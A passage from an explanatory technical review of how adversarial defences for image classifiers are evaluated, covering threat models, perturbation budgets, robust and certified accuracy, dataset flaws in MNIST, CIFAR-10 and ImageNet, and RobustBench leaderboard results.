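# Evaluating adversarial defences: test sets, filtering, sample size and the reporting of attack success

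## What an evaluation of a defence measures

An adversarial defence is a method for keeping a machine-learning model correct when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Researchers evaluate a defence by attacking the defended model and counting how often it still gives the right answer. The result is usually a percentage, and it also depends on which data the evaluators used, which inputs they attacked and how hard, and what they counted as a success. Most of the methods come from work on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

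### Adversarial examples

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a pattern to the photograph too faint for a person to notice, and ran both versions through the image classifier GoogLeNet. The classifier labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the picture.

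The pattern looks like noise, but the researchers computed it. They started from the cost function J, the number that training pushes down and that is high when the classifier is wrong. For every pixel value they worked out which direction of change would raise J, and then moved every value by the same small amount ε in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

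Here x is the picture, y its true label, θ the classifier's parameters and x′ the altered picture. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method.

The altered panda is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. The attack starts from the unaltered photograph, which is called the source input.

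### Threat models and perturbation budgets

The "stated limits" are part of a threat model, the set of assumptions made about an attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits can replace the image of the panda with one of a real gibbon.

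An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. In some applications only one kind of error matters. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about the reverse.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can typically only submit inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US standards institute NIST, uses "gray-box" for anything in between. Evaluators of defences mostly assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system's design is public and only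 something small and replaceable, such as a key, stays secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box ones, but the converse does not hold.

The permitted changes usually take the form of a perturbation budget, also written ε: the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, measured by a chosen distance. Two distances dominate. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance over all of them:

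$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \qquad\qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (x'_j - x_j)^2}$$

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, sets the attack budget for small colour pictures at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The two budgets permit different attacks. A 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 stays within the L∞ budget but gives an L2 distance of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L∞ budget. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues hold that anyone trying to break a defence must stay within the threat model its designers stated. Breaking it under another distance may be useful research, but it does not refute the original claim.

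Neither L∞ nor L2 distance describes real attackers very well. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. Small L∞ and L2 budgets are still useful because they are precise, and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

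Adversarial training is one of the few defences to have held up under repeated attack. Developers keep generating adversarial examples during training and feed them back to the model with their correct labels. This takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Take a test set of n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with true labels y₁, …, yₙ, and write f(x) for the class that the model assigns to x. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly:

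$$C = \frac{|\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}|}{n}$$

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. If a(xᵢ) is the input that attack a produces from xᵢ within the budget, then

$$R_a(\varepsilon) = \frac{|\{i : f(a(x_i)) = y_i\}|}{n}$$

An input that the model already gets wrong also counts as wrong when measuring robust accuracy, because leaving it unchanged is within any budget. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy. One of the leading entries on the RobustBench leaderboard, from March 2021, had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56% on 10,000 test pictures, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 for the attack.

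The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds. With A for the set of attacked inputs and S for those on which it succeeds,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{|S|}{|A|}$$

The evaluators have to state what A is. It may be smaller than the test set, so ASR does not always equal 100% minus robust accuracy.

### Upper and lower bounds

The quantity that a defender would like to know does not depend on any particular attack. It is the exact robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which no adversarial example exists anywhere within the budget:

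$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{|\{i : f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x_i, x') \le \varepsilon\}|}{n}$$

Checking every x′ by brute force is infeasible. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture can take up to 17 levels, so there are up to 17³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. A proof can cover many pictures at once, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with a single layer. This means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable on every such problem as the network grows.

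*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) shows why robustness is hard to prove. The networks it studies consist largely of units that pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero. Some units stay on, or stay off, whatever the attacker does within the budget. Others can switch, and k of these give up to 2ᵏ combinations to consider. The paper's verifier, a program that searches for a proof of robustness, gains most of its speed by showing early on that many units cannot switch.

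Evaluators who cannot compute the exact figure can enclose it from two sides. An attack that finds an adversarial example settles the matter for that input: the model is not robust there. An attack that finds nothing settles nothing, since a better attack might succeed. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound. A certificate works the other way. It is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input, and certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that carry such a proof. This is a lower bound, because an input without a proof may still be robust. Writing K(ε) for certified accuracy,

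$$K(\varepsilon) \;\le\; R(\varepsilon) \;\le\; R_a(\varepsilon)$$

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 test inputs right after an attack, and a verifier certifies 450 of them. The exact robust accuracy lies between 45% and 60%, and 150 inputs remain undecided. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes the aim of verification as narrowing this interval.

The interval occasionally closes, as it did when Tjeng and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits with an L∞ budget of 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the inputs and certified the rest, so the classifier's exact robust accuracy was 95.62%. Their verifier is complete, which means it reaches an answer on every input if it has enough time. Incomplete verifiers approximate the network's behaviour more loosely, so they run faster but leave some robust inputs undecided. *Improving Certified Robustness via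 Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still presents the choice as one between approximate bounds and more computation. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (November 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 61.5% on a small network for colour pictures under L2 changes. It gives its certified figures alongside upper bounds from projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps and pulls the input back inside the budget after each one.

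For larger networks the lower bound is often far too pessimistic, especially if the developers did not train the network with certification in mind. Croce and colleagues leave it out of their leaderboard for that reason. Most published robust accuracies are therefore upper bounds, and how close they are to the true value depends on the attack. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run in sequence, put the March 2021 entry at 66.58%, and the developers' own evaluation, which included a further attack, lowered that to 66.56%. A stronger attack can lower the bound much further when a defence scrambles the gradients that attacks rely on without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which evaluators design with full knowledge of the defence.

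Carlini and colleagues point out that a certificate covers only the listed test inputs, so it is weaker than a proof that a cipher is secure.

### Why random testing is not enough

Ordinary accuracy is easy to estimate. A few hundred or a few thousand random test inputs give a fair average. The worst case does not yield to the same treatment, and Carlini and colleagues make the point with a system that fails one time in a billion. Someone who tests it on a million random trials has a chance of seeing at least one failure of

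$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10^6} \approx 0.0009995$$

or just under 0.1%. In all likelihood the test ends with a clean record, exactly as it would for a system that never fails. A 95% chance of seeing one failure takes about three billion trials. An attacker does not wait for the rare case to turn up but searches for it.

In images, a change found by search usually has a much larger effect than a random change of the same size, and the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues explains why. Suppose a single unit multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, so the average effect is zero and, for weights of equal size, the typical effect is about εm√n. For an image with 3,072 values,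 the attacker's change shifts the sum about 55 times as much as a typical random change, even though both move each value by ε.

They also ran an experiment on handwritten digits, in which a network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples produced by the fast gradient sign method. Training on random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, with an error of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%. That figure overstates the strength of the defence, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on that attack alone. The results still show that adversarial training worked much better than noise against this attack.

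Random noise is still of minor use as a check on the attack. If it finds adversarial examples that the main attack missed, the main attack needs improvement.

### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation runs through roughly the following steps, and each involves a choice that can move the final percentage.

1. The evaluators pick a dataset. MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually in a version with 1,000 classes. All three have known weaknesses as tests of robustness. For a language model, the dataset is often a list of harmful requests and the attack a jailbreak, which is a prompt meant to get round the restrictions on what the model will produce.
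2. They choose which inputs to attack, for instance the whole test set, a random sample or a few from each class.
3. They decide whether to filter. Under correct-only filtering they attack and count only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.
4. They settle how many inputs to use. Strong attacks are slow, so the number is often well below the size of the test set.
5. They run the attacks, within the threat model and with at least one attack adapted to the defence.
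6. They count. If several attacks, or several tries of one attack, hit the same input, they need a rule for when it counts as broken.
7. They report the result, with the budget, the distance, the clean accuracy and the set that any success rate is a share of.

Papers typically describe their evaluations briefly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, ran AutoAttack on 1,024 validation examples for each model, at several L∞ budgets. A different number of examples, filter or set of attacks could produce a different percentage for the same model. Vassilev and colleagues call results in the field "routinely incomparable" because studies lack shared assumptions and methods. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the problem to the attack step, because researchers compare attacks on different models,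 with unverified code and unequal computing budgets.

### The 2019 checklist

The best-known guidance on evaluating defences is a paper by Carlini and colleagues. It grew out of *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018), a page of advice that Carlini had put online the year before. He has since marked that page as out of date and sends readers to the paper. Nine researchers from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen wrote the paper because other researchers had quickly shown that most published defences rested on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. Its core is a checklist in three parts: severe flaws that can void a result, common pitfalls, and pitfalls that concern only some defences. Carlini and colleagues included an item only if they knew of several failed evaluations that it would have exposed.

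Some items are sanity tests. A larger budget should never lower the success rate, and a multi-step attack should succeed more often than a single-step one. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a paper reports higher accuracy at that budget, its attack is faulty.

The checklist's writers call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and tell readers not to follow them blindly. A useless defence might satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy them all. The document is dated 18 February 2019, and the writers expected the common mistakes to change. Researchers still cite it in 2026, but they do not always act on it. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence that a leading security conference had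 accepted even though its evaluation ignored the recommended guidance and the paper's own figures showed that something was wrong. The evaluation code contained a bug, and after Carlini changed one line, the model's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

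## MNIST: why results on handwritten digits often fail to carry over

MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image, so an attacker has 784 values to change. Chris Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun assembled the set in 1994 from NIST's collections of digits written by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. They scaled each digit to fit a 20-by-20 box and centred it in the image, which leaves a border that is almost always blank.

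Early defence papers used MNIST because networks for it are small and train quickly. An ordinary network classifies about 99% of the test digits correctly, so nearly every error under attack comes from the attack. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, recall that robustness to small changes in MNIST digits began as a toy task for comparing models. By 2019, MNIST was the only dataset on which researchers considered robustness even close to solved.

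Adversarial training worked much less well on colour pictures than on handwritten digits. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used projected gradient descent for adversarial training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Against their strongest attacks, the MNIST network kept an accuracy of 89.3% with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network kept only 45.8% with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), even though this let the attacker change each pixel only about a tenth as much.

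The two networks had different designs, but the data also affect robustness. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared three network designs on both datasets. The MNIST models were more robust at every stage of training examined, except that one design showed no difference after its first pass through the data.

### Nearly black-and-white pixels

Most MNIST pixels are either background or solid ink. On a scale from 0 for background to 1 for full ink, *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) puts about 82% of them near 0 and 8% near 1. That leaves about a tenth in between, typically at the edges of strokes. A defender can exploit this by rounding every pixel value v before classification, a step known as binarisation:

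$$b(v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The usual L∞ budget for MNIST is 0.3, so an attacker can raise a background pixel from 0 to at most 0.3 and lower a solid ink pixel from 1 to no less than 0.7. Rounding returns these pixels to 0 and 1, so the classifier receives the same values as it would without the attack. The attack can only push a pixel across the rounding threshold of 0.5 if it starts between 0.2 and 0.8. For example, an edge pixel at 0.6 can drop to 0.3, which rounds to 0.

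Rounding protects colour photographs much less because their pixel values spread over the whole range. Many of these values lie close to the threshold, so a small change pushes them across it. Rounding also erases detail that the classifier needs.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many training examples ordinary and robust classification need on two artificial problems, each with two classes and d features. In the first, every feature is a class average plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. In the second, every feature is either −1 or +1 and is more likely to take the value typical of its class. The paper sets the noise so that, with high probability, one training example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error on either problem. On the Gaussian problem, robustness to a fixed L∞ budget requires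 roughly √d times as many examples, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning algorithm. On the binary problem, one example is still enough if the classifier first replaces each feature by its sign. This step undoes the attack completely, because a change smaller than 1 cannot alter a feature's sign.

They then tried the idea on real images by replacing a network's first layer with fixed thresholds. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, this alone gave nearly the best robustness known at the time, but on CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that robustness also varies sharply between altered versions of the same dataset, and questions whether some datasets are representative enough for comparing defences.

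### Thresholds inside a trained network

Mądry and colleagues did not build any thresholds into their MNIST network, but adversarial training produced them anyway. The first layer had 32 filters, each of which would normally combine a small patch of neighbouring pixels. Mądry and colleagues found that the trained network used only three of them, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter just rescales the picture. Together with the offset and the cut-off at zero that follow it, it computes

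$$\max(0,\; \alpha v - \beta)$$

for constants α and β. The output is zero for every pixel value below β/α, so an attacker who cannot lift a background pixel above that level has no effect on the rest of the network.

The thresholds were only part of the defence. When the researchers built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, projected gradient descent fooled the resulting models on every test image. One weakness of such a filter is that, unlike full rounding, it passes on every change to a bright pixel.

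### The same network under other distances

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the network of Mądry and colleagues with a wide range of attacks under three distances, L∞, L2 and L0. L0 counts the changed pixels, however much each one changes. They compared that network with an undefended one, with one whose only defence was rounding, and with their own design, analysis by synthesis (ABS). ABS learns a separate generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the picture. The table gives the accuracy left after all the attacks for each distance.

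| Model | L∞ budget 0.3 | L2 budget 1.5 | L0 budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Rounding only | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS with rounding | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network did best in the first column and worst in the last, where even the undefended network beat it. Rounding is similarly weak under L2. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.5 can raise nine background pixels from 0 to 0.5, because √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5. Rounding then raises all nine to 1, which makes the perturbation larger.

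Schott and colleagues conclude that adversarial training did not do much better than rounding, though this depends on the measure. The median L∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example they found was 0.34 for both networks, but at the usual budget of 0.3 the adversarially trained network was 24 percentage points more accurate. That budget also favours this network because it was trained at 0.3. Its accuracy fell from 88% at 0.3 to 50% at 0.34, and Schott and colleagues note that ABS with rounding would have been well ahead at a budget of 0.35.

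Mądry and colleagues trained their network for L∞ only, so its failure under other distances does not refute their main result. But they also reported good resistance to L2 attacks, and that finding did not hold up. Their gradient-based attack had suggested a median L2 distance above 5, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final answers, reduced it to 1.4. The gradient-based attack may have done so badly because pixels below a threshold pass back no gradient.

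ABS did not transfer easily either. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 it classified only 54% of unaltered test pictures correctly.

### Limits on any MNIST result

No defence can beat guesswork once the L∞ budget reaches 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every image uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, based on tests with only the fast gradient sign method. For L2, Carlini and colleagues note that the median distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9. An attacker with a budget of 9 could therefore replace more than half of the digits with genuine examples of another digit, so a median adversarial distance above 9 points to a faulty attack.

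Even the usual budget of 0.3 may be too large. Robust accuracy assumes that the true label stays the same within the budget, but Jacobsen and colleagues showed that on MNIST it sometimes changes. For each source digit, they found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and then moved each pixel of the source towards it by up to 0.3. Human evaluators saw a different digit in 21% of cases. On these successful examples, L∞-robust models agreed with the human label less than 5% of the time.

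The standard formula counts this as robustness because the models kept the original label. It would count a classifier as broken if its answer changed when the people's did. Rounding can cause an extreme form of the same problem because it erases strokes fainter than 0.5. Jacobsen and colleagues give an example in which a 1 and a 4 become identical after rounding.

### Ten detectors on two datasets

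Some defences try to detect adversarial examples and reject them instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and bypassed all of them with attacks adapted to each one. Several had seemed much more effective on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

The most effective detector on MNIST used kernel density estimation. It compares the activity in the network's last hidden layer with the activity that training images of the predicted class produce, and flags inputs that look unusual. On MNIST it caught attacks that were not designed to evade it. An attack adapted to the detector still succeeded, but the average L2 change rose from 2.05 on an undefended network to 3.81, which is large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even against attacks that were not adapted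 to it, and in 80% of cases it scored the adversarial image as more typical than the original.

Another detector worked because MNIST digits have a blank border. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered from most to least by how much their weights vary across the dataset. In adversarial digits, the last patterns had unusually large weights. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always 0 in a real digit but slightly above 0 after a typical attack. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and they found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images in that dataset. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it by not changing the weights of the last patterns.

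Two more detectors were trained directly on adversarial examples. On MNIST, they caught at least 98% of attacks that were not designed to evade them. On CIFAR-10, they wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary pictures when catching 70% of such attacks.

One detector, unusually, worked better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. It switched off parts of the network at random and flagged inputs on which the network's answers varied. It caught 95% of non-adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 and 75% on MNIST. Attacks adapted to the detector beat it on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 they needed about five times the usual change to the image, which was still too small to see. MNIST results therefore do not always overstate how well a defence works, though they are a poor guide to results on other datasets.

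Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to test on more than MNIST and considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable task at the time. They expected that researchers might need harder datasets, such as ImageNet, as defences improved. They also recommended testing defences against strong iterative attacks and against attackers who know about the defence. For detectors, they recommended reporting correct detections and false alarms separately.

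### The lost test digits

Overuse is another possible reason to distrust MNIST. Researchers have reported results on the same 10,000 test digits for decades, and may have gradually fitted their models to that sample. The creators prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the rest were lost.

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recovered the other 50,000 test images and called the reconstructed dataset QMNIST. They rebuilt the original image processing from old descriptions and a surviving piece of code, then refined it until its output nearly matched the known MNIST training images. In a typical image, no pixel was off by more than one of the 255 grey levels. The reconstruction also showed that the second half of the standard test set, which census employees wrote, is much cleaner than the first.

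Models did slightly worse on the recovered digits. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, had an error rate of 0.82% on the usual 10,000 test digits and 1.08% on the other 50,000. The more modern ResNet-18 had error rates of 0.41% and 0.51%, and the best model in the study had 0.24% and 0.32%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the best model stayed first. Yadav and Bottou explain that everyone uses the same digits, so an unusually easy or hard sample affects all models in much the same way. They found that repeated use had done real damage, but far less than many had feared, and they consider a change in the type of data much more dangerous.

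The study measured ordinary errors, not robustness, so it does not settle how far defences have adapted to the test set. But the effect of test-set overuse on ordinary accuracy is a fraction of a percentage point, whereas the gap in robust accuracy between MNIST and CIFAR-10 was more than 40 points.

### What MNIST is still good for

MNIST remains useful where small size is an advantage, as in exact verification. Tjeng and colleagues, for example, computed the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier. Verification research has since extended to colour pictures, including the November 2026 work on affine-image propagation, but the networks involved are often still small.

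The dataset is also convenient for debugging. Researchers can quickly run an attack to convergence and compare the result with known limits. They can sometimes read a network's parameters directly, as Mądry and colleagues did with their three filters. A defence's failure on MNIST is more informative than its success. Jacobsen and colleagues call MNIST typically a poor choice for studying defences, but add that if a defence against small L∞ or L2 changes works anywhere, it should work on MNIST.

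Fashion-MNIST, released in 2017, is a harder replacement for MNIST in the same format. It has 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes, also 28 by 28 pixels, so code for MNIST needs little or no change. Clothes have shading and texture, so rounding the pixels to black and white loses more information than it does with digits. But the pictures are still small, centred and colourless, so a good result on them does not replace a test on natural photographs.

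## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: labels, duplicates, perturbation budgets and repeated use

CIFAR-10 replaced MNIST as the main dataset for testing image defences. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, small enough to keep the compute needed for training and attacks manageable. ImageNet is closer to real applications but requires far more compute. Both datasets have flaws that affect robust accuracy, some by a fraction of a percentage point and some by much more.

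### Why 8/255 became the standard budget

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, traces this standard budget to Mądry and colleagues, who used it for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017. They released the network publicly, it held up under many later evaluations, and it became common to test new attacks on it.

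The budget also separates defended networks from undefended ones. On the RobustBench leaderboard, an ordinary network's accuracy falls from 94.78% on clean images to 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the network of Mądry and colleagues still classifies 44.04% of images correctly. Croce and colleagues, who set up the leaderboard, took their budgets from the literature and assumed that a change within the budget should leave a picture's true class the same. Human tests have since shown that this is not always true. Seven entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard use a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255, which is slightly easier to defend against.

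For ImageNet the leaderboard uses 4/255. This is half the CIFAR-10 limit on the change to each value, but ImageNet pictures have many more values. A typical input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, and changing each by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of √150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1, compared with 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255. ImageNet networks also work at different resolutions, so the same limit allows attackers a larger total change against networks that take larger inputs. Croce and colleagues treat resolution as a design choice, like architecture, and apply 4/255 to every model.

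Most of the research has stayed on CIFAR-10 because adversarial training takes so much computation. It usually runs a ten-step attack on every training picture, so each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) also identifies this computation as the obstacle to using larger models and datasets. In 2023, Singh, Croce and Hein still described the method as well studied on CIFAR but unexplored on ImageNet with modern network designs, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*.

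### The leading results in 2026

As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was published by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The table shows the highest entry from each of several years, using the lowest robust accuracy any evaluation has found for it.

| Year of entry | Additional training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
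|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | other photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Every entry in the table relies on adversarial training. Much of the later progress came from more data and larger networks.

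The second-placed network scores higher than the first under AutoAttack alone. It uses a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small variations of its internal features around their average. Adding this operation to the leading network raised its AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. Evaluators then tried an adaptive attack that runs the network normally but replaces the operation with a smoother function when computing gradients. The score fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. For the best network of 2023, the operation raised the score from 71.07% to 72.08%, and the adaptive attack lowered it to 68.94%. The operation apparently obstructed the standard attack without making either network more robust.

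This casts doubt on the ImageNet record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 analysis of the RobustBench entries, lists another MeanSparse network as the ImageNet leader, with 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.80% clean accuracy. The robust figure comes from AutoAttack alone. An adaptive attack as effective as the two on CIFAR-10, which lowered the networks' robust accuracy by 2.2 and 3.1 percentage points, would reduce it to 59% or 60%.

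Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so neither record has changed for about two years. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from the leaderboard: those whose gradients are zero, those that make random choices, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. These features often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. The exclusions make the scores more reliable but, as Croce and colleagues acknowledge, may steer researchers away from such designs.

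### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually report a model's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary model would have achieved. Bunzel compared each of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with the best ordinary model on the same dataset and, where possible, with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

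| Benchmark | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better designs and sometimes more data. The estimate is still rough. For 94 of the 184 matched models, no one had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a related one. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact. The reference accuracies come from different papers with different training methods. Some figure captions in Bunzel's paper also contradict its tables, though the tabulated accuracies for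 the top CIFAR-10 models agree with RobustBench.

The gap is smaller for the strongest defences. On unaltered pictures, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 5.85 points below the best ordinary model, and the ten most robust ImageNet models average 13.06 points below the best ordinary ImageNet model. The gap is much larger for a small CIFAR-10 network trained for certification, which classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, almost 55 points below the best ordinary model. But its robust accuracy is known almost exactly, because it lies between its certified accuracy of 32.24% and the 32.64% that remains after AutoAttack.

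### Wrong labels and near-duplicates

Some test images have the wrong label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten common test sets and asked crowd workers to check them. The workers confirmed 54 errors in the CIFAR-10 test set (0.54%) and errors in about 6% of the ImageNet validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. These figures are lower bounds, because the workers checked only flagged images.

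If a picture of a cat has the label "dog", a classifier that recognises the cat is counted as wrong both before and after an attack. A classifier that answers "dog" is counted as robust if it still gives that answer after the attack. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has an accuracy of 99.50%, or 50 errors on 10,000 pictures, so it must have reproduced at least four of the 54 disputed labels. Label errors change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most about half a percentage point. On ImageNet the effect could reach several points, which is more than the gap between many competing defences. The effect may also differ between models, since Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks tend to reproduce labelling errors more than smaller ones.

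Test pictures that nearly duplicate training pictures make a test easier, because a network can get them right by memorising the training pictures. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a network to find the most similar training picture for each test picture in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then inspected the pairs by eye. They found that 3.3% of test pictures in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. They replaced these test pictures with new ones to make two cleaner test sets, ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100, and left the training sets unchanged.

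Their study measured ordinary accuracy, but we can also estimate the most that duplicates could raise robust accuracy. Suppose that a network has a true robust accuracy of 73% on new pictures and, in the worst case, resists every attack on the duplicates. The duplicates then raise its score by 3.3% × 27%, or about 0.9 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, this is small compared with the differences between generations of defences, but not compared with those between neighbouring entries on the leaderboard.

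### Pictures whose class changes within the budget

A larger problem is that an attack at 8/255 can change a picture enough that people would also classify it differently. Such changes were once easy to overlook because attacks on undefended networks mostly produce patterns that look like noise. To fool a robust network, an attack often has to alter features that people also rely on, so the problem becomes more visible as defences improve.

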